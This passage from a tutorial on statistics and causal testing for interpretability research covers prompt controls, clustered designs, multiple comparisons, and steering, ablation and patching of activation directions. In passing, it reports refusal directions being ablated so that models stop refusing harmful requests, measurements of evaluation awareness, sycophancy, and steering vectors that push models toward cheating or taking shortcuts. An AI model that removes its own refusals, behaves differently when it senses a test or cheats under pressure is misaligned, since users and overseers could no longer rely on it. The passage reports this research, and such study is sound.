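The researcher reads the activation at the colon before the model's reply and uses a dozen pilot prompts, which are not used again, to choose the layer. Before running the main test, the researcher writes down the layer, the token, the prompts, the prediction and the planned statistical analysis.

Choosing the prompts, controls or statistics after seeing the readings makes a false positive more likely. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes the same problem in brain research, where scientists have picked the time window to analyze after looking at the recorded curves.

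Smaller choices also affect the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of a published procedure for measuring evaluation awareness, all consistent with its description but different in details such as which layers counted and how the prompt file marked a new line. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor he measured.

### Writing and checking the prompts

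Urgent messages are often bad news, so the researcher crosses urgency with pleasantness. Each of 24 templates comes in four versions. Here is one template with its readings:

| Version | Prompt | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| urgent, unpleasant | My trial starts in ten minutes. Which bus goes to the courthouse? | 3.1 |
| not urgent, unpleasant | My trial starts in ten weeks. Which bus goes to the courthouse? | 2.2 |
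| urgent, pleasant | My wedding starts in ten minutes. Which bus goes to the courthouse? | 2.7 |
| not urgent, pleasant | My wedding starts in ten weeks. Which bus goes to the courthouse? | 2.0 |

If every template contrasted "minutes" with "weeks", a direction that responds only to the word "minutes" would pass the test. Other templates therefore express urgency differently, such as with a bathtub that is nearly overflowing rather than half full, or a phone battery at 2 percent rather than 92 percent.

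A program can check that the versions have the same number of tokens, but people have to judge their urgency and politeness. Two readers who don't know the hypothesis rate all 96 prompts for both qualities, from 1 to 7, in random order. Urgency averages 5.9 for the urgent versions and 1.8 for the others, while politeness averages 4.1 and 4.0. If the readers find one urgent version ruder than its partner, the researcher rewrites it before taking any readings from the model, because rewriting templates afterwards would make it possible to keep only the ones that gave the expected result.

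The test also needs cases where the researcher already knows the answer. Suppose the direction came from plain statements such as "This is urgent" and "There's no hurry". New statements of this kind are a positive control, because the direction should respond to them whatever it represents. The readings for urgent and non-urgent statements differ by 2.0 on average. If they didn't differ, something would be wrong with the measurement, and finding no difference on the 24 templates would be uninformative. A negative control is a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "bus" with "tram", which moves the reading by only 0.02 on average.

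*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests whether a model has computed an intermediate result, such as a + b, or merely holds traces of a and b. A positive control exposed a flaw in the first version of the test, which compared how accurately probes could read different combinations of the two inputs. The test failed to detect the result in Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote it down, when the model had almost certainly computed it. At that token, probes could read even random functions of the two inputs with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, so accuracy couldn't single out the right combination. Merin switched to a measure based on shares of variance, settled its details, and confirmed that it passed two new positive controls. Under the study's rules, a test whose positive control fails is recorded as "unscorable" instead of as a negative result.

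### Why the template counts and not the prompt

The researcher has 96 readings but only 24 independent cases. All four prompts about the courthouse share most of their words, so anything odd about those words affects all four. Running the same prompt again doesn't add an independent case either, because the model computes the same activations each time.

A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures the loss of information:

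design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of observations per template and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same template. The researcher has 48 pairs of urgent and non-urgent prompts, two per template. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1.8, and the 48 pairs give about as much information as 48 / 1.8 = 27 independent pairs. With 50 paraphrased pairs per template and the same correlation, the design effect would be 40.2, so the 50 pairs from each template would give little more information than one independent pair.

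In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of treating the particular words or sentences in an experiment as if they were the whole language. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of language models and recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate both the average effect and how much it varies between items. Simpler methods are enough when each template contributes only one number.

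In Noël's data, adding test items would improve the measurement far less than adding framings. He estimated the proportion of variance in evaluation-awareness scores that reflects real differences between models. With one pair of framings, the proportion was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise it only to 0.021, but an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541.

### From 96 readings to a result

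For each template, the researcher averages the two differences between urgent and non-urgent prompts. For the courthouse template, this gives

½[(3.1 − 2.2) + (2.7 − 2.0)] = 0.8

These are the results for all 24 templates, in order of size:

−0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4

The reading rises in 20 of the 24 templates. The sign test asks how often this would happen if each template were equally likely to rise or fall. The number of ways to get 20 or more rises, divided by the number of possible outcomes, is

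(10,626 + 2,024 + 276 + 24 + 1) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0008

This is a one-sided probability, which is appropriate because the researcher predicted a rise beforehand.

If both pairs in each template agreed and the researcher counted them as 40 rises in 48 independent cases, the probability would drop to 0.0000017. The evidence would seem more than 400 times stronger, although the second pair in each template added almost no information.

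The sign test does not measure the size of the differences, which average 0.51. To get an interval for this average, the researcher draws 24 templates at random from the list, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. Drawing whole templates keeps related prompts together. The researcher repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages run from about 0.32 to 0.70.

The ends of this interval are approximate. Standard methods for clustered data tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should produce 5 percent false positives can produce 8 to 12 percent.

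### Large effects, small effects and no effect

An effect can be small even when the probability is small. The average difference of 0.51 is only about a quarter of the difference in the positive control. Suppose the readings of both urgent and non-urgent requests follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A random urgent request would have a higher reading than a random non-urgent one only 64 percent of the time. The direction responds to urgency in this example, but it would be a poor detector of it. With 400 templates and the same spread, even a difference of 0.05 would be statistically significant, though it would be useless in practice.

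The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Suppose readings are 0.06 higher for the unpleasant versions than for the pleasant ones, with a 90 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.23. The interval includes zero, but also effects almost half as large as the effect of urgency. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that such a result is only an absence of evidence for a difference.

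To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the researcher has to specify the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure for testing whether the true effect lies between the positive and negative values of this margin. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval fits between those values. If the researcher had set a margin of 0.25 beforehand, the effect of unpleasantness would count as negligible, but with a margin of 0.20 the result would be inconclusive. The difference between the readers' politeness ratings of 4.1 and 4.0 needs the same test.

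Merin builds such margins into the verdicts. A positive verdict requires an effect of at least 0.30 on the study's scale, a negative one requires the upper end of the interval to be below 0.10, and anything between is "unclear". Merin set the 0.30 threshold using 420 simulated sets of activations that mixed the inputs but contained no computed result, multiplying the largest effect among them, 0.19, by 1.5 and rounding up. None of 420 new simulations reached the threshold, though one of 270 did in a later experiment.

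### Control directions and nonsense words

The positive and negative controls for urgency use different prompts with the same direction. Another kind of control keeps the prompts and changes the direction.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used both a control direction and a control text. They wrote nine short stories, one each for categories such as joy, disgust and neutral. Two annotators reviewed the stories without knowing how the directions performed. A language model paraphrased each story 50 times, and the researchers averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over the paraphrases. They took the direction along which the nine averages differed most as their valence direction. It separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, while random directions of the same length scored about 0.51.

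For the control text, they replaced the content words in the nine stories with invented words that sound like English. They kept the grammar and function words, so "You open the fridge" might become "You plim the drusk". A direction built from these stories scored about 0.52 on the same film reviews. The original score therefore can't come from the stories' grammar or layout.

Radwan and colleagues conclude that the signal is in the semantic content. That is reasonable if "content" includes the meanings of single words, because the nonsense versions remove words like "sour" and "died" along with the situations they describe. Shuffling the words within each story would be a useful control. If a direction computed from the shuffled stories still scored around 0.8, emotional vocabulary alone could explain the result.

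The random directions are a less informative control than the nonsense stories. A random direction and its exact reverse are equally likely, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The average AUROC over random directions is therefore always about 0.5, even for texts that are very easy to tell apart. The spread is more informative than the average. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the scores of random directions clustered tightly around 0.5 at every layer of six models, so an arbitrary direction rarely separated those prompts.

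Even so, random directions are easy to outperform. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three kinds of control with a direction for resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They added each direction to Qwen3-14B's activations, at strengths adjusted to disturb unrelated text equally, and measured how much the model's answers changed.

| Control direction | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real direction | Controls with a larger effect |
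|---|---|---|
| random | 0.014 | 0 of 320 |
| random, but within the eight directions along which activations vary most | 0.34 | 0 of 320 |
| rebuilt from the same prompt pairs after random swaps within pairs | 0.58 | 4 of 320 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any other. If the tested direction has a larger effect than a random one, this shows only that it does more than a push in an arbitrary direction would.

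The swapped pairs are a harder control, but the directions they produce can be too similar to the real one. If all the pairs differed in exactly the same way, random swaps would give back the original direction or its reverse after rescaling. In this experiment, a quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly copies. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines along with the result. Some of Noël's shuffled directions may also have scored well because they kept much of the original.

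The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. With B control directions, the minimum is 1 / (B + 1). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 random relabelings per test, so its p-values could not go below 1/21, or about 0.048.

### Choosing a feature and testing it on the same prompts

The urgency test started with one direction, but a researcher might instead search an SAE for an urgency feature. Suppose 5,000 features are active enough on the 24 templates to test. Even if none of them has anything to do with urgency, about 4 (5,000 × 0.00077) should rise in at least 20 templates by chance. If the researcher picks one of these and reports a probability of 0.0008 from the same templates, that figure is meaningless, because it applies only to a feature chosen before seeing the results.

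*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because it uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Testing on new templates solves the problem, since a feature picked by luck would rise in only about 12 of 24 new templates.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) contains both a well-protected analysis and one that Lee labels exploratory. Lee used 17 contradictions, paradoxes and conceptual puzzles, such as a figure that is both a square and a circle. Each had an original version, three rewordings and a coherent control, making 85 prompts. Lee ran them through Gemma 3 4B and recorded its activations.

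The protected analysis trained probes to tell coherent prompts from the rest. Lee kept the five versions of each case together, so no probe was tested on a case it had trained on in another wording. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for length or wording. Lee then shuffled the labels within each case 1,999 times, which gave p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with that many shuffles. Multiplying by 35, the number of depths tested, gave 0.0175. Lee acknowledges that one confound remains. Every coherent prompt was written as a control, so the probe could have learned some other difference between the controls and the remaining prompts.

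The exploratory analysis looked for SAE features that favor one kind of prompt. Lee selected two features per label and displayed their activity on the same 85 prompts. Feature 753, for example, was active on 9 percent of the paradoxes and nothing else. That sounds specific, but 9 percent of 32 paradoxes is three prompts. If a feature were active on three random prompts, the chance that all three would be paradoxes is

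(32/85) × (31/84) × (30/83) ≈ 0.05

If just 40 features were each active on three prompts, we would expect about two like this one by chance. The three prompts could also be rewordings of a single paradox. It is therefore right to call the result exploratory and treat the feature as a candidate for a new test.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) avoids circular analysis by using separate texts to train its SAEs, choose features and evaluate the chosen features. It also shows that simple ways of choosing features can fail. Ranking features by how often they were active picked ones that were always active and had "the" as their top token. Ranking by selectivity initially picked features whose top tokens appeared only 3 to 29 times in new text, too few to test.

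### Screening thousands of features

When the researcher wants all the urgency features instead of only the best one, the strictest approach is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 5,000 features, each would have to rise in at least 23 of the 24 templates to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent, but it misses many weaker features.

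False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false finds among the selected features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p at rank k ≤ k · q / m

and accepts the first k features. Suppose m is 5,000, the researcher allows a false share q of 10 percent, and 60 features rise in at least 20 templates. The cutoff at rank 60 is 60 × 0.1 / 5,000 = 0.0012. Since 0.0008 is lower, all 60 pass. Chance would produce about 4 such features, or some 6 percent of the 60. If only 20 features did this well, the cutoff at rank 20 would be 0.0004, and a feature that rose in exactly 20 templates would not pass at that rank. Chance would then account for about a fifth of the finds.

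*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to thousands of pairs of behaviors to see how steering one behavior changes another. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs passed at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent. The researchers also repeated the measurement on separate halves of their prompts and reported the smallest effect they could detect, which helps readers interpret the pairs that didn't pass. But they treated up to 96 prompts per test as independent, although the prompts came from only six types of request. If steering affects prompts of the same type similarly, the p-values are too small, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix this.

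SAE features are also correlated, which the basic version of the procedure doesn't fully allow for. Enkhbayar's knockoffs, described earlier, do take correlations into account. However, Enkhbayar generated them as if the readings followed a joint bell curve, while most SAE readings are exactly zero. The 10 percent limit on false finds therefore depends on how accurate this approximation is.

Correcting for many tests doesn't remove the need for controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard brain scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. Without correction, some of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correction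 removes the weak correlations, but a probe can remain accurate because even random weights pass along information about which words are in the text. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's score on a trained model with its score on one with random weights.

### Prompts written by language models

A language model could write hundreds of urgency templates in minutes, and the extra variety in wording can help. When Radwan and colleagues increased the number of model-written paraphrases per story from 1 to 50, the AUROC on film reviews rose from 0.74 to about 0.83. Paraphrases average out the quirks of single sentences, but paraphrases of nine stories still cover only nine situations.

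Model-written text can also differ from real text. The same method produced a toxicity direction that scored only 0.59 on real toxic comments. Radwan and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have made its toxic stories too mild, although representing toxicity may also take more than one direction. A model asked for urgent messages could instead exaggerate the urgency with capital letters and exclamation marks, which real users in a hurry may leave out.

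One safeguard is to have a model write varied sentences but use a fixed rule to create the contrast within each pair. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), GPT-4o wrote source sentences that fit fixed templates, and a program applied a rule to make the incorrect half of each pair. Filters removed sentences that the program couldn't parse or that used words outside a fixed list. The researcher testing urgency could similarly ask a model for everyday situations, then use a rule to change only the deadline.

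Selection becomes a problem again when prompts are easy to generate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that researchers can now try many prompt variations quickly, which makes false positives more likely. A researcher who generates ten sets of templates and reports only the one that worked has still run ten tests. Templates from one model may also repeat the same situations. If 30 out of 200 are about missed trains and 20 are about burning dinners, they are not 200 independent examples, so the blinded readers should also group templates by situation before anyone counts them.

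## What prompt tests show about cause and what needs intervention inside the model

The claim that an "afraid" direction affects a model's replies involves two causal links:

prompt → reading → output

A controlled prompt test examines the first link. If a researcher edits a prompt and the reading changes, the edit caused the change, because nothing else differed between the two runs. The target concept was the cause if it was the only thing the edit changed, but if the edit also made the prompt longer or more alarming, one of those changes could be the cause instead.

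The test provides no evidence about the second link, from the reading to the reply. An edit that makes a prompt more frightening usually changes both, but the prompt could affect each separately. In that case, changing the reading alone would not change the reply.

### A perfect reading that the output doesn't depend on

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three numbers and combines them into an output:

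h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Suppose x is the amount of danger in a prompt and the output, which always equals x, is the urgency of the reply. When x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x = 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

h₁ has no effect on the output, because its weight is 0, but it would still pass a prompt test completely. Its reading rises with the danger, there are no confounds, and its correlation with the output is exactly 1. The output depends entirely on h₃, which has the same reading as h₁ on every input.

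More prompts wouldn't help. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Ordinary prompts show how the output behaves only for the activations they produce, which here all have the form (x, 0, x). The rules "output = h₁", "output = h₃" and "output = h₃ − 100h₂" agree on all of these activations but predict different results if someone changes one of the numbers. To choose between the rules, a researcher has to change the activation or look at the weights.

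### Three interventions

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, which has length 1, to the activation:

h → h + αv

It tests sufficiency, meaning whether a higher reading is enough to change the output as predicted. Ablation removes the direction:

h → h − (h · v)v

It tests necessity, meaning whether the behavior disappears without the direction. Activation swapping, also known as activation patching, uses two matched prompts, A and B. The researcher runs the model on B but replaces B's reading with the one from A:

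h_B → h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v)v

Swapping tests mediation, meaning whether the effect of the prompt on the output passes through the direction. If y is the output, then

mediated share = (y after the swap − y for B) / (y for A − y for B)

These are the results of all three in the small network, starting from x = 1 with an output of 1:

| Direction | Readings at x = 1 and x = 5 | Output after adding 4 | Output after ablation | Output after swapping in the reading from x = 5 |
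|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 and 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The direction h₃ passes every test, with a mediated share of 1, and h₁ fails every test. Steering with h₂ has the largest effect in the table, although its reading is 0 for every input and removing it changes nothing. So a direction that changes the output under steering may play no part when nobody intervenes.

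Gupta and colleagues single out Arditi and colleagues (2024) as a good example of causal evidence. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in several open models and ablated it. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal. The benchmark scores matter because a model whose output had become incoherent would also stop refusing.

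Researchers can also combine interventions to trace a path through the layers. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) describes ablating the emotion features in one layer and then restoring the features in a later layer to their normal values. If this recovers some of the lost emotion signal, the earlier features act partly through the later ones.

### When ablation and steering mislead

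Ablation can make a direction look unnecessary even though the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues mention evidence that some components of language models act as backups, which become active only after a researcher disables another component. The behavior then continues, even though the disabled component had been producing it.

Ablation can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept the direction is named after. Khan and colleagues therefore compare removing their emotion directions with removing random sets of directions, adjusted to change the activations by the same amount. They point out that this controls for the size of the change but not for its effects later in the network.

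Setting a reading to zero can be a drastic change. If a reading varies between 49 and 51 on ordinary text, zero is far outside its normal range, and setting it to the average would be a smaller change. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that ablation at the last layer sometimes does too little and sometimes makes the output collapse. Its emotion experiment also tests whether removing one emotion's direction leaves the others intact. For example, with the "happy" direction removed, the model has to write a story about a happy character and then stories about sad, angry and frightened characters.

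Steering needs the same kind of check. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests steering in models that accept images as well as text. Adding an emotion vector derived from images raised the probability of the matching emotion and, on average, lowered the probabilities of the other five. The paper also tests random vectors of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

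Even a selective effect doesn't show what a direction responds to. As explained earlier, amplifying a feature that responds to the word "wait" could improve reasoning scores. A drop in scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, would be just as ambiguous, because amplifying any feature too strongly can lower scores, even if the feature does respond to reasoning.

### A swap that creates its own effect

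Activation swapping seems safer than steering because the new reading comes from a real prompt. Makelov and colleagues show that it can still mislead. In their small network, take the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ in equal parts. Its readings at x = 1 and x = 5 are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Swapping the second reading into the run with x = 1 adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

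output = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The mediated share is 1, the same as for h₃, although the network doesn't use this direction. The reading differs between the two inputs only because of h₁, and the swap changes the output only because of h₂, which is normally inactive. No input could produce the activation (3, 2, 1).

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early open model. The task is to continue sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". The model solves it partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had traced this information to certain attention heads and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction inside that MLP so that swapping activations along it between prompts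 with the names in opposite orders would shift the model toward the wrong name. They trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
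|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the part that the MLP's output weights cancel | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the part that the relevant attention heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP removes almost half the preference, but swapping the MLP's whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream instead, where all the information at a token has to pass.

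### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed the method that finds these directions, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think such results reflect how networks spread information over many numbers.

They argue that the check in the table's second row would reject even h₃, the direction that the small network really uses. The check removes the part of a direction that the output weights cancel. For h₃ = (0, 0, 1), that part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect disappears.

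This calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, while a swap normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because the network's output depends on only one combination of the three numbers, 2h₂ + h₃, and what remains of either direction points that way. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works. The check is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

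Wu and colleagues also think that changing 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of them right. They object to the log-odds measure too, because it would count a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent as removing half the preference. That objection is fair, but GPT-2 typically favors the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 percent of that preference in log-odds leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a real change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this signal, and that three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

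When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a swap changed the answer 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent of the time in the MLP, so they agree with Makelov and colleagues that the information is in the residual stream. The two groups disagree mostly about what to call the MLP result. The most useful check on what a model does with ordinary prompts is to swap the whole component as well. If that has no effect but swapping one direction inside it does, the smaller swap has probably produced an activation that no prompt would. The component might also contain two directions whose effects normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge but consider less likely.

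A difference of means is less vulnerable to this problem, because a number that never varies adds nothing to it. In the small network, it gives the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, and a swap along this direction correctly yields 5. But half of the direction's reading comes from h₁, which doesn't affect the output. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the model uses everything the direction measures.

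### Whether readings predict the effect of an intervention

For a real model, a researcher can estimate the effect of an intervention from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. In the small network the gradient is (0, 2, 1), and the 0 shows that h₁ is unused. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the planned change to the activation and average the result over prompts.

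They compared this gradient estimate with predictions from readings, using four combinations of model and SAE. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical ranking of readings barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards because it shows a contrast, so the overall results are better evidence. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear prediction from the readings.

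Guessing would be right about half the time, but this result doesn't mean that readings usually point the wrong way. The linear prediction used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens, which probably explains many of the failures. The evaluation also used groups of at most eleven similar prompts, and more varied prompts might have produced better predictions. Even so, the gradient is a better way to choose features for steering or ablation, and it takes only one extra pass through the model per prompt.

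Failed steering weakens a claim about mechanism, but it does not make a direction useless as a monitor. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that steering with directions that can detect empathy produced at most a partial shift in automated empathy scores. Gupta and colleagues explain that the best vector for predicting a behavior can differ from the best one for changing it.

### Steering the meaning or the letter

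Steering can also appear to work because of how the researcher asks the question. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, studied NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built directions from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". Adding the direction from "taboo" to "expected" made the model more likely to answer C. The direction could have changed how the model classified the behavior, or it could have only made the letter C more likely.

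To test whether each direction represented the judgment or the letter, the researchers kept the direction fixed and changed what the letters meant. If A now means "expected", a direction for that judgment should make A more likely, while a direction for the letter should still make C more likely. The table gives the average change in log-likelihood across four open models, minus the change from random directions.

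| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The shift toward the original letter stays large in every row, while the shift toward the intended meaning mostly disappears. When the researchers replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the options, a direction for C shifted answers toward Z or 3 wherever it appeared on the list. A component with 15.4 percent of a direction's squared length accounted for 96.3 percent of the effect. The result is less surprising because the researchers had built the directions at the last token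 before the answer, where the model is about to choose a letter.

When models judged whether actions were bad, okay or good, steering followed the meaning of the answer more than its letter. On a test of logical relations between sentences, steering followed the letter overall but the meaning in the Qwen model. Researchers who steer multiple-choice answers should therefore repeat the test with the letters reassigned.

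### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment avoids this problem. They wrote 64 activities, from helping with poetry to planning a terrorist attack, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities, labeled A and B, it would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a general push toward one letter would cancel out. They then used the answers to compute an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

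Across the activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with these Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities, leaving the others unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77 percent with the "blissful" vector or 15 percent with the "hostile" one.

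They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's reading had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference (r = 0.85). An arbitrary disturbance wouldn't produce this pattern, so the experiment is good evidence for the second causal link. It is weaker evidence that the model uses 35 separate emotions. Suppose the model's choices depended only on a direction p for pleasantness. Steering with a vector v would then change preference in proportion to v · p, and the correlation between v's reading and preference would also largely depend on v · p. The steering effects would therefore still closely track the correlations across the 35 vectors, even if nothing specific to bliss or hostility affected the choice. Sofroniew and colleagues also conclude that pleasantness explains much of the relationship.

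The strength of the steering is another concern. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation. The unsteered "blissful" readings for the 64 activities run from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosines, as other readings in the paper are, steering raises the cosine to about 0.45, more than ten times the highest unsteered value. The researchers also asked the model to describe activities under steering. With "blissful" steering at a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used for the Elo results, it left out the fraud and described brightening someone's day. Part of the 212 points may therefore come from the model failing to process what the activity was.

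Steering was necessary because correlation alone could not show in which layers the direction strongly affects the choice. The readings correlated with preference about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. In the other layers, the reading predicts the choice, but changing the reading has little effect on the choice, as with h₁ in the small network.

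The experiment tests sufficiency, while a test of mediation would use much smaller changes. A researcher could raise the "blissful" reading on the fraud prompt from −0.009 to 0.013, the reading on the prompt about comforting someone who is struggling. If the model's preference barely changed, the "blissful" direction would explain little of the ordinary difference in preference between the two activities.

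### A reversed sign in Llama

Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The readings again predicted preference, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering mostly had the opposite effect, and only 3 of 35 vectors changed preference in the expected direction. "Content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Across the vectors, the correlation between how well a reading correlated with preference and how much steering changed preference was −0.962.

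Hong may be right about the sign of this correlation. He says that pleasant vectors raised Llama's preference for helpful activities but greatly lowered its preference for unsafe ones, so the average fell. He also takes the size of the correlation as evidence of a strong causal structure, but a correlation measures only how closely the points follow a line, and these effects are tiny. A loss of 4.6 Elo points lowers a 50 percent chance of winning to 49.3 percent. Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores, but that range is only about 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the effect of the pleasant vector is about 46 times smaller.

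The choice of layer could explain more of the reversal. Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the network, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers and found little effect elsewhere. In an earlier run with fewer emotions and stories, Hong found the expected sign for all 10 vectors tested, so the reversal could also depend on how he made the vectors. Steering Llama at each layer in turn and reporting safe and unsafe activities separately would test these explanations.

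*Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a pilot with four prompts that offered the model a shortcut. In a 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of taking the shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 percent, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8 percent. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, "pressure" lowered it from 15.8 to 11.8 percent, and "calm" raised it to 27.2 percent. Four prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but both studies suggest that one can't predict even the sign of a direction's effect from its name alone.

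### Emotions or situations?

Even if steering with the "desperate" vector reliably makes a model cheat, the vector could represent something other than desperation. Peiris proposes that models represent features of their situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would pick up whatever part of these representations correlates with emotion words.

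This rival hypothesis predicts most of the same results as the view that the vectors represent emotions that affect the model's behavior. A story about a desperate character usually describes someone with few options left, so under either hypothesis the "desperate" vector will respond to similar scenes and resemble the vectors for similar emotions. Steering with it will also work if the model's behavior depends on the situation, because the vector contains part of the representation of that situation.

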